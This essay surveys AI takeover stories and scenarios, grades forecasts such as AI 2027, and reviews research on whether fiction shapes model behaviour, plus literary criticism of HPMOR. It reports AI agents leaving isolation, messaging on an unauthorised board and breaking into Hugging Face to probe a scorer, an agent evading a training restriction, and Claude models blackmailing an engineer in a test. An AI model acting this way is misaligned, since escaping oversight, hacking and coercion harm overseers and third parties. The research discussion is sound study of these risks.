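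That comparison works only if the AI is already trying to win. In all three of these stories, the system also reasons in a form that people can't read. AI Impacts hoped vignettes would reveal recurring themes like this one, which suggests that companies could take the precaution of building systems that reason in ordinary language.

### Twenty steps at ninety per cent

The standard objection to a detailed scenario is that every detail makes it less likely. If a takeover story has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a chance of

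0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If each step in a takeover story is 80% likely, a story with about twenty steps has roughly a 1% chance of happening in full. A reader who finds each step believable may still think the whole story is likely. This adds arithmetic to Yudkowsky's earlier warning against treating fiction as evidence.

Christiano acknowledged in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". The usual reply is that a story shows only one of many possible routes. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano told his audience that they could cut almost any single thing he said and some risk would remain. For example, an AI that fails to steal money might earn it instead.

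Suppose each of the twenty steps has an alternative that works half the time when the first attempt fails. The chance of getting past each step rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of getting past all twenty rises to 36%. If the alternatives work nine times in ten, the overall chance is 82%. The same story can therefore support almost any estimate of how likely the takeover is, depending on how many alternatives each step has, and takeover stories rarely include that information.

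The reply also has a limit, because some steps belong to every route. An AI has to become capable enough to take over, and it has to have aims that people would want to stop. A reader who gives a 20% chance to an AI having such aims can't get a total above 20%, however many escape plans the writers invent. The objection is therefore best applied to the few steps that all the stories share. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote about the Babyeaters, did something like this in a 2021 report. He divided the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six general steps, multiplied his estimates and got about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

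Scenarios that turn out well need the same scrutiny, because a story in which companies notice each problem in time and governments cooperate also depends on many steps. People who dismiss takeover stories for having too many steps seldom count the steps in the futures they expect.

Other forecasters write several scenarios at once, which makes it harder for readers to mistake one for the forecast. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts Kokotajlo's single account with the sets of scenarios that Shell publishes for energy and the UN's climate panel uses for how society might develop. But a single account like Kokotajlo's is easier to grade, because a forecaster who publishes five scenarios can usually point to one that came close.

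### What the 2021 story got right

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, grades 35 claims from the story's 2022–2024 sections. It rates 19 as entirely right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two are each one too low.) The share that was entirely right fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The most impressive prediction was for the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024, which was about right. The worst were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage.

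The grader spent about an hour scoring Kokotajlo's predictions and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were easy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, but he wrote them more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

The later years are now ready for the same rough treatment.

| Claim | Year in the story | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies make AIs think for longer instead of just making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
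| AIs play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| Researchers set traps for AIs and get alarming results that shock few people | 2025 | Mostly right |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, and sooner |
| Money pours into chips, but world growth doesn't speed up | 2026 | Right so far |
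| AIs become useful agents largely by training on games | 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| The internet splits into four territories, each with its own AI propaganda | 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Chatbots tell users that the system is rigged and that they want a shared utopia | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo predicted technology much better than society. His account of 2024, for example, mentions Kamala Harris's election. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the date of American limits on chip exports and a predicted wave of propaganda that never came. Alexander had written AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so he had some reason to be generous.

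The story's largest omission is programming. Kokotajlo mentions a tool that builds personal websites, but his AIs of 2026 are mostly friends, shopping assistants and gaming companions. The coding agents of the real 2026 matter far more to the kind of takeover he planned to set in 2027.

He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that did better, and nobody seems to have done so. That is some evidence of skill, though few people tried. One LessWrong user wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would already have considered most of the story the rather boring default, so it is hard to know how much credit he deserves. The parts that came true concern computing power, products and money, so they don't test whether an AI would want to take over, which he left out.

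### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives many more figures. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
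| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the speed, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32 months. The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

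The 65% comes from averaging within each category first, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. The coding test was also a poor measure. Less than two weeks after the grading, OpenAI said that at least 59% of the 138 difficult problems it had checked had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. The AI Futures Project later estimated a higher overall pace.

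The time horizon is the hardest measure to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Progress was at 66% of the speed shown in a graph published with the scenario. But the graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the speed that the underlying model gave for a central path. The forecast's grade therefore depends on whether progress is compared with the published graph or with the model's output.

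The most detailed outside critique came from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, in June 2025. One of his targets was a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, then every later doubling, however many there are, fits into

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The horizon becomes infinite in five years, and its starting point has little effect on the forecast. Reaching a target twenty doublings away takes about 53 months. If today's AIs were a million times worse, the target would be forty doublings away, but reaching it would take only about 59 months. The forecast therefore relies more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data.

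The reason given for that shape was that someone who can do a two-year project needs few skills beyond those required for a one-year project. Since then, the evaluation group METR has reported that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three or four months more recently. This speedup matches the curve, but a single jump to a faster steady rate would look the same so far.

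Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in "AI as Normal Technology", also published in April 2025. They argued that powerful methods take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to change and mistakes can have serious consequences. On this view, *AI 2027* could be right about progress in laboratories but wrong about how quickly armies and factories would adopt AI. The two groups later wrote a joint essay about what they agreed on, published on the AI Futures Project's site in November 2025.

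The title of AI 2027 has also caused trouble. Astral Codex Ten introduced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Its writers moved their expected dates later during 2025, and in January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. By April, the AI Futures Project had subtitled its new forecast "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

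In *AI 2027*, the leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's revenue had already passed $65 billion by the end of July. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, still well below the scenario's figure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

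In Gwern's story, an AI leaves its test environment to get at whatever is scoring it. Something like this happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR published a report of its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

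As in Gwern's plot, a system went outside its test because of its score, and its makers were slow to notice. But the agents were already taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was much closer to their assignment than it was for Gwern's system, whose training covered almost everything. METR also describes the agents' aim as limited. They were more interested in how one test's scorer worked than in stealing the answers, while Gwern's system wants to control its reward forever and concludes that it must take over the world.

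About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack. They may have been busy or may never have seen the messages, so this doesn't show that they objected. Still, takeover stories seldom show copies of one AI acting differently. In Gwern's story, every copy works for the same end, which makes them much harder to stop. The real agents also left many messages that METR could read.

The incident makes one step in the story much more believable. If nothing else has changed, someone who had given that step a one-in-four chance should now think the whole story about four times as likely as before. The story is still unlikely, because its probability was very small before and the incident doesn't make the steps about rapid self-improvement and world conquest any more believable.

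Christiano had worried in 2019 that people might correct small failures so well that no medium-sized warning ever came. This incident looks like such a warning, and OpenAI's first pause followed it. The second, broader pause came after another of its agents got past a restriction during training on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot.

### Stories about what to do

By 2026 the form had spread. In January the AI Futures Project published a story by Steven Veld about several superhuman AIs competing for control, and in February a vignette about a financial crisis in 2028 appeared on LessWrong. The largest new scenario, *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, came out on 9 July, two days before the Hugging Face attack began. It describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence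 arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls Plan A a wish list. The conjunction objection applies more strongly to it than to the takeover stories. A forecaster who is wrong about the route can still be right about the outcome, because other routes may lead there too. A plan needs at least one route that works, and opponents can try to block them all. If the deal needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the deal has about a 35% chance unless the plan includes fallbacks for steps that fail.

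Such a plan needs detail to be checkable, but the detail also makes it long and strange. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said they had always struggled to see who these scenarios were for, because politicians don't know or care about some of the subjects. Twelve weeks after *AI 2040* came out, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

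## Stories that language models learn from (2025–2026)

The system in Gwern's story reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy and starts to wonder whether it is Clippy. Real language models learn from pages like that too. In pretraining, a company trains a model to predict text from a large part of the web. In post-training, it then teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant. A model that can predict stories in which an AI lies to its makers has learned what such an AI would do next. If someone tells the model that it is an AI and puts it in a similar situation, it may do the same.

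Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers didn't intend, and the misalignment is self-fulfilling if text describing it helped to cause it. The text need not be fiction. Safety papers describe scheming AIs in more detail than most novels do, so the people trying hardest to prevent a takeover may have written some of the most harmful training data. Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

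His proposed remedies are for the companies that train models, and he doesn't want people who worry about AI to stop writing:

- **Filtering.** Remove text about misbehaving AIs.
- **Upweighting.** Add more text about AIs that behave well.
- **Conditional pretraining.** Label good and bad examples during training, then have the finished model always continue from the good label.
- **Gradient routing.** Confine what the model learns from the bad text to one part of the network, which the company can later delete.
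- **Changing self-associations.** Give the model a new word for itself, one that no old story has used for a villain.

### The same model with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

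To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. The bad action always has some appeal, such as letting the model avoid shutdown or gain resources. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question, based on Agent-4's plans for its successor, asks whether the model would build a successor that shares its developers' goals or one that is secretly loyal to the model itself.

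For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, AI models also wrote millions of training documents. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effects of training carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

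The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The last column is for post-trained models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text, with bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
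| Web text, with bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Web text, with good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Web text, with good AIs added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, although the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples throughout was 36 points before post-training and about 25 after it. The gap might widen again later, since according to the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material moved models back towards their rates before post-training.

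The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 51% suggests indifference more than a preference for bad behaviour. The 74% is well above chance, but that model saw the bad examples concentrated at the very end of training. When the researchers spread bad examples throughout training, as they are in web data, the model ended up better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model. They suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it.

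The model trained on almost no text about AI supports Turner's view more directly, since it did better than the ordinary model both before and after post-training. But the filter removed about 9% of the training documents, including most ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots, so the result can't show how much of the harm came from fiction. The researchers also couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance, because they trained each version only once. A single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

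### Five thousand novels

Aaron Silverbook had already started a project called *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, with a budget of about $5,000. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he announced the first result, 5,000 AI-written novels that retell old plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil.

Silverbook borrowed plots because the models that wrote the novels ran on too long, didn't keep track of the storylines they opened, and blurred everything together. He gave them summaries with a beginning, middle and end, plus three random plot devices from TV Tropes for variety. The critic rhorst guessed in *Machining Friction* that the results would be "mind-numbingly dull".

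His second collection tested Turner's idea of giving the model a new identity. It has 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, in which angelic beings are unfailingly good to people in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. Silverbook first chose an obscure diamond symbol as their name, but a reader pointed out that people who post mystical conversations with chatbots already used it. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, planned to use a completely new token instead.

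Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. This made some plots awkward, because the obvious villain for a story about reducing existential risk is a cartoonish one who wants to destroy the world.

Tice and colleagues tested both collections, and neither did nearly as well as their own documents. They suggest that too much of the fiction is about scenery and other characters, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a question about shutdown. Their own documents also had an advantage because they covered the same situations as the test. The angel stories did better than ordinary web text when the researchers told the model that it was one of the beings. But the researchers had also filtered most text about AI out of that model's training data, which alone had lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so this comparison doesn't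 show how much the stories helped.

Silverbook called the result mildly positive in his second report, *Special Persona Training*, but became more pessimistic about fiction as training data. He thought a model needed much more repetition than his stories had, even though they were already far too repetitive for people to enjoy. Next he wanted to try the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

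### Anthropic's stories about calm machines

Anthropic has had better results with fiction. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that an AI could pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction. ("Hyperstition" means ideas that help make themselves true.) The company also had to explain why, in a test with an invented company, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer after reading in the e-mails that he was about to wipe the model and was having an affair.

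In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

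Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on new documents before the usual chat training. Documents about Claude's constitution and many positive stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about an AI having a difficult conversation, setting boundaries and staying calm. The Next Web (2026) reported that the fictional AIs faced the same kind of trap as in the test. That would have made the result much less impressive, but Kutasov and colleagues say the stories weren't aimed at those situations.

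The stories include the character's thoughts, which may matter, judging by another of their experiments. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI avoiding such traps only lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Under Yudkowsky's 2009 standard for rational fiction, readers also follow the hero's thoughts.

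A set of conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas was more efficient than fiction. It reduced the 22% to about 1% with 3 million tokens, while the 12,000 stories had 30 million.

These results don't prove that evil robots in fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. The model could have learned blackmail from thrillers about employees who are about to lose their jobs. To find out, someone would have to remove only the stories about evil AIs from the training data and repeat the test.

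### Learning to sound good

A model that has read thousands of documents about the right answer may learn to give that answer without becoming any safer. Tice and colleagues asked their models to choose between two written options, and the models were too small to carry out long tasks. In their tests, good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

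Kutasov and colleagues used tests in which the model acts, which are harder to pass by reciting principles. They still found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on situations much like the blackmail test and almost never failed it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, common remedies, including mixing in good data, may hide misalignment rather than remove it.

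The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives another reason to doubt that stories matter much. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that its share will grow. The piece discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which invented documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more. Even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

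They also pointed out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. A reader replied that a model might fall back on characters from its training data in situations that post-training hadn't prepared it for. Anthropic later explained the blackmail the same way, so the reader seems to have been right about that case. But the AI Futures Project worries more that a model rewarded for finishing difficult tasks will learn to pursue success by any means, and stories about kind AIs may do little to prevent that. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have become interested in their scorer without having read Gwern's fiction.

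### What this means for takeover stories

A single takeover story is a tiny part of a model's training data. A scenario of 30,000 words is about 40,000 tokens, so it would take nearly 140,000 such scenarios to match the bad documents that Tice and colleagues spread through training. Even that much text didn't make the model worse after post-training. Bad documents at the very end of training had a larger effect, and a company can choose what its model is trained on at that stage.

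One possible exception is a story that a model could take to be about itself. The AI Futures Project admits that if its scenario came true in enough detail, an AI might identify with the AI in it. An expert told the group that research papers describing the bad behaviour of a real, named model pose a greater risk. The AIs in takeover stories usually have invented names, such as Agent-4 or Sable, and the risk of a model identifying with them is a good reason to keep using such names.

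If writers stopped depicting harmful AI, people would lose descriptions of dangers they may need to recognise. Those descriptions might also be useful for training models. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the LessWrong user Jozdien argued that a model that has never read about cheating to earn reward may still discover it in training, and will then be less able to recognise and correct it. The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Their documents about well-behaved AI often show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, so the documents have to describe the bad action too.

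The results also don't show that takeover stories are wrong about the danger, but they make a correct prediction slightly harder to interpret. An AI that behaves like the one in a story may have learned that behavior from the story.

Writers who are still worried can add a canary string, a unique line of characters that lets a company find the text and leave it out of training. Adding one takes almost no effort, but the string works only if the company looks for it, and people who quote the story elsewhere will usually omit it.

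## Critics of the fiction as persuasion, self-mythology and ideology (2012–2026)

People can also learn a role from a story. Critics accused the community's fiction of teaching readers a bad one long before anyone tested whether language models learn roles this way. Most write about HPMOR, the one work that many outsiders have heard of. Some say that it uses teaching as a cover for recruitment, or that its hero is a flattering portrait of the author. Others say that it spreads a Silicon Valley creed about escaping death, or even that it helped lead a few readers to violence.

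### An excellent marketing strategy

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, gave an early and approving account of HPMOR as persuasion in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012). He knew Yudkowsky and had given money to his institute. Miller called the story an "excellent marketing strategy" for a prediction about AI that sounds like pseudoscience to most people, since readers who would have dismissed the prediction might consider it after learning to reason better. He also called the plan "profoundly arrogant" because it assumes that people who become more rational will come to agree with Yudkowsky, though he thought Yudkowsky was right.

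According to Fanlore's page on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, many fan fiction readers felt the story was "bait" because of its messages and Yudkowsky's "aggressive cross-marketing" for his institute and for CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning. He did use the story to ask for donations to CFAR, so readers who came for Harry Potter had some reason to feel tricked.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky planned it that way. He told Vice in 2015 that the plot had "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. He mentioned the size of Rowling's readership only as a reason he might give afterwards. The plot has no AI, so a reader who skipped the author's notes could finish all 122 chapters without learning that he worried about it.

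Persuasion is manipulative when it would work just as well for a false conclusion as for a true one, as flattery and fear do. Teaching people to look for evidence against their own guesses isn't manipulative in this sense, because it helps them tell false claims from true ones. An author who teaches this and then presents his own views risks having his pupils test those views the same way, and LessWrong commenters have spent years pointing out flaws in Yudkowsky's parables. Miller's charge of arrogance is therefore nearly the opposite of a charge of manipulation, since an arrogant teacher expects his views to survive the scrutiny that a manipulator tries to avoid.

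A course can be slanted even if every lesson in it is sound. Someone who wants people to accept a strange prediction could teach them only why people wrongly dismiss such predictions, for instance because they sound absurd, and leave out why people wrongly accept them, for instance because a brilliant teacher told them a vivid story. HPMOR covers wrongly accepting ideas too. The number puzzle on the train is a warning about anyone's favourite theory, and Harry himself is deceived by a brilliant teacher. But Yudkowsky also makes readers love a boy who wants to end death, and affection for a character can make a false conclusion as persuasive as a true one. Like many novels with a purpose, HPMOR is mostly teaching, with some manipulation mixed in.

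Law & Liberty, an online magazine, praised Yudkowsky for working the lessons into the plot so well that they do "not seem like preaching". A critic could quote that as an accusation, because people argue less with a lesson they don't notice. However, some of the chapter titles name the research behind them, such as the Stanford Prison Experiment, so a curious reader can look it up. (Anyone who does will find that many psychologists no longer trust that experiment.)

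The most enthusiastic defence comes from Scott Alexander. In his *Book review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admits that he once gently suggested to Yudkowsky, then almost the only person working full-time on AI risk, that fan fiction was a poor use of his time. He now says Yudkowsky proved the doubters "wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". He still meets MIT students working on AI safety who credit their advisers in public but admit in private that the fan fiction led them to the field. Alexander reckons the story brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor" at the salaries AI companies now offer.

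At $10 million each, $3 billion would be 300 researchers, and some of them would have come anyway. Some also work for companies that Yudkowsky wants to stop, so it is odd to count their work as free labour for him. Alexander is answering people who thought HPMOR wouldn't work, but the readers who called it bait never doubted that it did. To answer them, he would need students who say that the story taught them to check an argument, and that the argument then convinced them.

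In the same review, Alexander criticises Yudkowsky's newer fiction as close to manipulative. The story of Sable, the AI that causes a plague in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends on a "parallel scaling technique" that makes Sable far cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. AI companies do get better answers by running a model many times in parallel, but Alexander knows of nothing that helps so much. The technique makes one AI suddenly dangerous, when otherwise many competing AIs would improve gradually over years. Alexander and the authors disagree about whether AI would become dangerous that suddenly, and he asks why they introduced the technique "besides to rig the game in their favor".

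Alexander had helped to write a rival scenario, *AI 2027*, but his objection is good. If a story assumes the disputed point, readers learn nothing about that point, however convincing they find the rest. The Sable chapters still work on some people who resist the argument. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay, disliked almost everything about the book but thought these chapters were its best part.

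### The only sane person

In *Harry Potter and the method of Rationality*, a reader on the forum of the games company Paizo made a blunt charge of self-mythology. After years of friends' recommendations, the reader had tried the first few chapters of Yudkowsky's novel and thought Harry sounded like a mouthpiece for "an author obsessed with his own intelligence". Harry's story also resembles Yudkowsky's life. Harry is a gifted boy who learned mostly outside school, he sees what the adults miss, and the survival of the world depends on him. Yudkowsky never went to high school and has spent his adult life warning of a danger that most people ignored. Critics add that Yudkowsky offers his readers the same flattering role.

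Yudkowsky accepts most of the likeness. In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview, Gretta asked him about his characters' flaws. He said that Harry is "me at age eighteen" with two role-playing-game scores swapped and all the brakes taken off. He also described Professor Quirrell as an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry, which makes the villain partly a self-portrait too.

He told Gretta that a good source for a character's flaws is a mistake the author once made while trying to do the right thing and can still forgive. This is sensible advice for making a character believable, but it limits how critical a self-portrait can be. Looking back, he sees himself as someone who charged ahead and made mistakes, but who also "got some things right that others got wrong".

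His best answer to the charge is that many people at Hogwarts besides Harry feel surrounded by lunatics. He lists Quirrell, Dumbledore, Hermione, McGonagall and two members of the Bones family, and adds that Draco certainly sees himself that way. If so many people have this feeling, it can't be a reliable sign of being right, and a reader who notices this should trust their own version of it less. But he also says that most of them have "considerable justification", and a chart in the interview names only one main character according to prophecy, so Harry really is as important as he thinks.

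Yudkowsky also offers a test that critics could apply to Harry. Fan fiction readers call a perfect character who takes over the plot a Mary Sue. He deliberately gave Hermione all the usual signs of one. She comes back from the dead, has teeth made of unicorn horn, and is secretly McGonagall's great-niece. He argues that a character is a Mary Sue only if the story rearranges itself around her, and that nobody minds Hermione's traits because this story doesn't.

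In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry partly passes this test. Hermione beats him in every class except broomstick riding, and Quirrell fools him for most of a year. Yudkowsky had planned for Harry to escape from the wizards' prison on a rocket without any help, but changed this when he realised that Harry would have died.

The adults, however, do behave as Harry's plot requires. Yudkowsky knows that a child in serious trouble should tell a grown-up, and remembers wondering how to "prevent these people from being sensible". So he had Harry watch Dumbledore set fire to a chicken, and had McGonagall tell Harry that she didn't want to hear anything bad about Quirrell. These scenes solve the plot problem neatly, but a reader who doesn't see why they are there may conclude that clever children have nobody to ask for help.

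Readers also pick up far less than an author expects, which Yudkowsky calls the main thing HPMOR taught him as a writer. He had thought it obvious that Quirrell was Voldemort, as in Rowling's first book, but readers came up with many other theories. People who missed that could easily miss the hints that Harry is often wrong, though some readers caught them. *Harry Potter meets rationality* (2011), a blog review, explained that Harry makes mistakes because he has the same cognitive biases as everyone else. According to TV Tropes, readers see him as anything from a model of goodness to a near-villain, depending mostly on whether they share his philosophy and can put up with his smugness.

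WSCFriedman's 2026 essay *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie* suggests a better defence, although it was written to settle an argument about plot. Alexander Wales, who wrote *The Metropolitan Man*, had complained that HPMOR's main plot starts very late. WSCFriedman replies that a single plot runs from near the beginning and offers four ways to see it, two of them headed "Hannibal, But With Kids!" and "The Siege of the Soul". If the plot is a murderer's attempt to win over a child, then the man who keeps telling Harry how exceptional he is wants to use him. On that reading, Yudkowsky is warning readers against the role of the exceptional person, which critics say he offers them.

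The ending is harder to defend this way, because Harry saves himself alone with a minute of brilliant thought. A commenter under Gretta's interview preferred the end of *Veil of Darkness*, a video game in which an ordinary man kills a thousand-year-old vampire. The man nails the vampire's coffin shut, wears garlic, and eats a mushroom that blinds him so the vampire can't control his mind. Readers could use that lesson about preparation in their own lives. Another commenter answered that a clever vampire would have guarded his coffin, so only a surprise could beat him. That is true of clever vampires, but it makes the world's safety depend on a genius having a good idea in time.

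### The wish to become a god

Tara Isabella Burton, a novelist who writes about religion, made the best-known version of the ideology charge in 2023. Her essay *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, is mainly about "postrationalists", people who grew disillusioned with the community and looked for something more mystical. She sees Harry's wish to understand magic and become a god as the community's own wish to get beyond human limits. Mind Matters (2023) quotes her on Silicon Valley's faith in clever founders who could get everyone out of "the mess of being human".

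The later fiction gives Burton more evidence. In *Project Lawful*, Keltham becomes a god and forces the other gods to reform the world. But the community's stories are also full of godlike powers that go wrong, including CelestAI and the withered creature in "Failed Utopia #4-2". People who simply expected machines to save them would be unlikely to write so much horror about it. Burton could answer that the hope and the horror share the premise that a clever enough mind could remake everything. That is true, but the premise's resemblance to a religious belief doesn't show that it is false.

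Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* puts Yudkowsky beside Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, two writers of the neoreactionary movement, which rejects democracy. She reads all three partly as horror writers whose reasoning leads them to monsters. Yudkowsky's monster is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that would punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped to build it. The idea came from a 2010 LessWrong post, which Yudkowsky deleted.

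Harry's contempt for ordinary people is the best evidence in HPMOR for a link with such politics. He calls most of the wizards he meets NPCs, the term for background game characters that no player controls. One fan had taken this as a joke about Rowling's minor characters and was disturbed by the idea that Yudkowsky might mean it about real people.

The way Yudkowsky writes those minor characters counts against this. Rowling's Crabbe and Goyle are just thugs, but Yudkowsky's have watched plays about a pair of villains and think they should be like them. He describes Draco as a good boy who wants to live up to his father's morals and has never been told that he is the villain. Some neoreactionaries did post on LessWrong, but Scott Alexander published a very long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013.

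Critics can easily move from discussing the fiction to discussing extremism without arguing that the two are connected. In *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, Anthea discusses HPMOR critically with two friends who are new to it. Her further reading for the first episode is the story's first chapter, Sandifer's book on the far right, and a podcast series about a group connected with several killings. A listener who follows the list will probably look for signs of a cult in the rest of the story.

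In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the futures promised by technology billionaires and AI theorists, such as superintelligence, endless life and colonies in space, rest on bad science. He thinks these ideas also suit people who profit from endless growth. The scientific criticism is a serious objection to the fiction, because an author can invent uploading in a sentence and never has to make it work. The point about profit adds nothing to that objection, because whether the uploading in *Friendship is Optimal* is possible doesn't depend on who likes the idea. Yudkowsky's latest stories also don't suit the AI industry, since he wants governments to stop it from building superintelligence.

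Watkins goes furthest, saying that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI, but "about and against death". His evidence is Yudkowsky's response to the death of his younger brother Yehuda in 2004, aged 19. Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy that refused any comfort, and he gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory. Watkins also draws on the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people imagine an apocalypse because they want history to have an ending, as stories do.

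Yudkowsky has never hidden any of this, and in HPMOR the monsters are shadows of death. Fear of death also fits badly with his change of mind. As a young man he hoped that superhuman AI would end death. He now thinks it would kill everyone, so he would give up what once looked like the fastest way to get what he most wants. Watkins could reply that an apocalypse satisfies the same need. But if hoping for AI and dreading it are both signs of fearing death, nothing Yudkowsky could have written about AI would count against the theory.

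### Shared reading and six deaths

The Spectator made the most serious accusation in one sentence of a book review, which said that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story "inspired" Caroline Ellison and the activist known as Ziz. Ellison ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and the press calls Ziz's followers Zizians.

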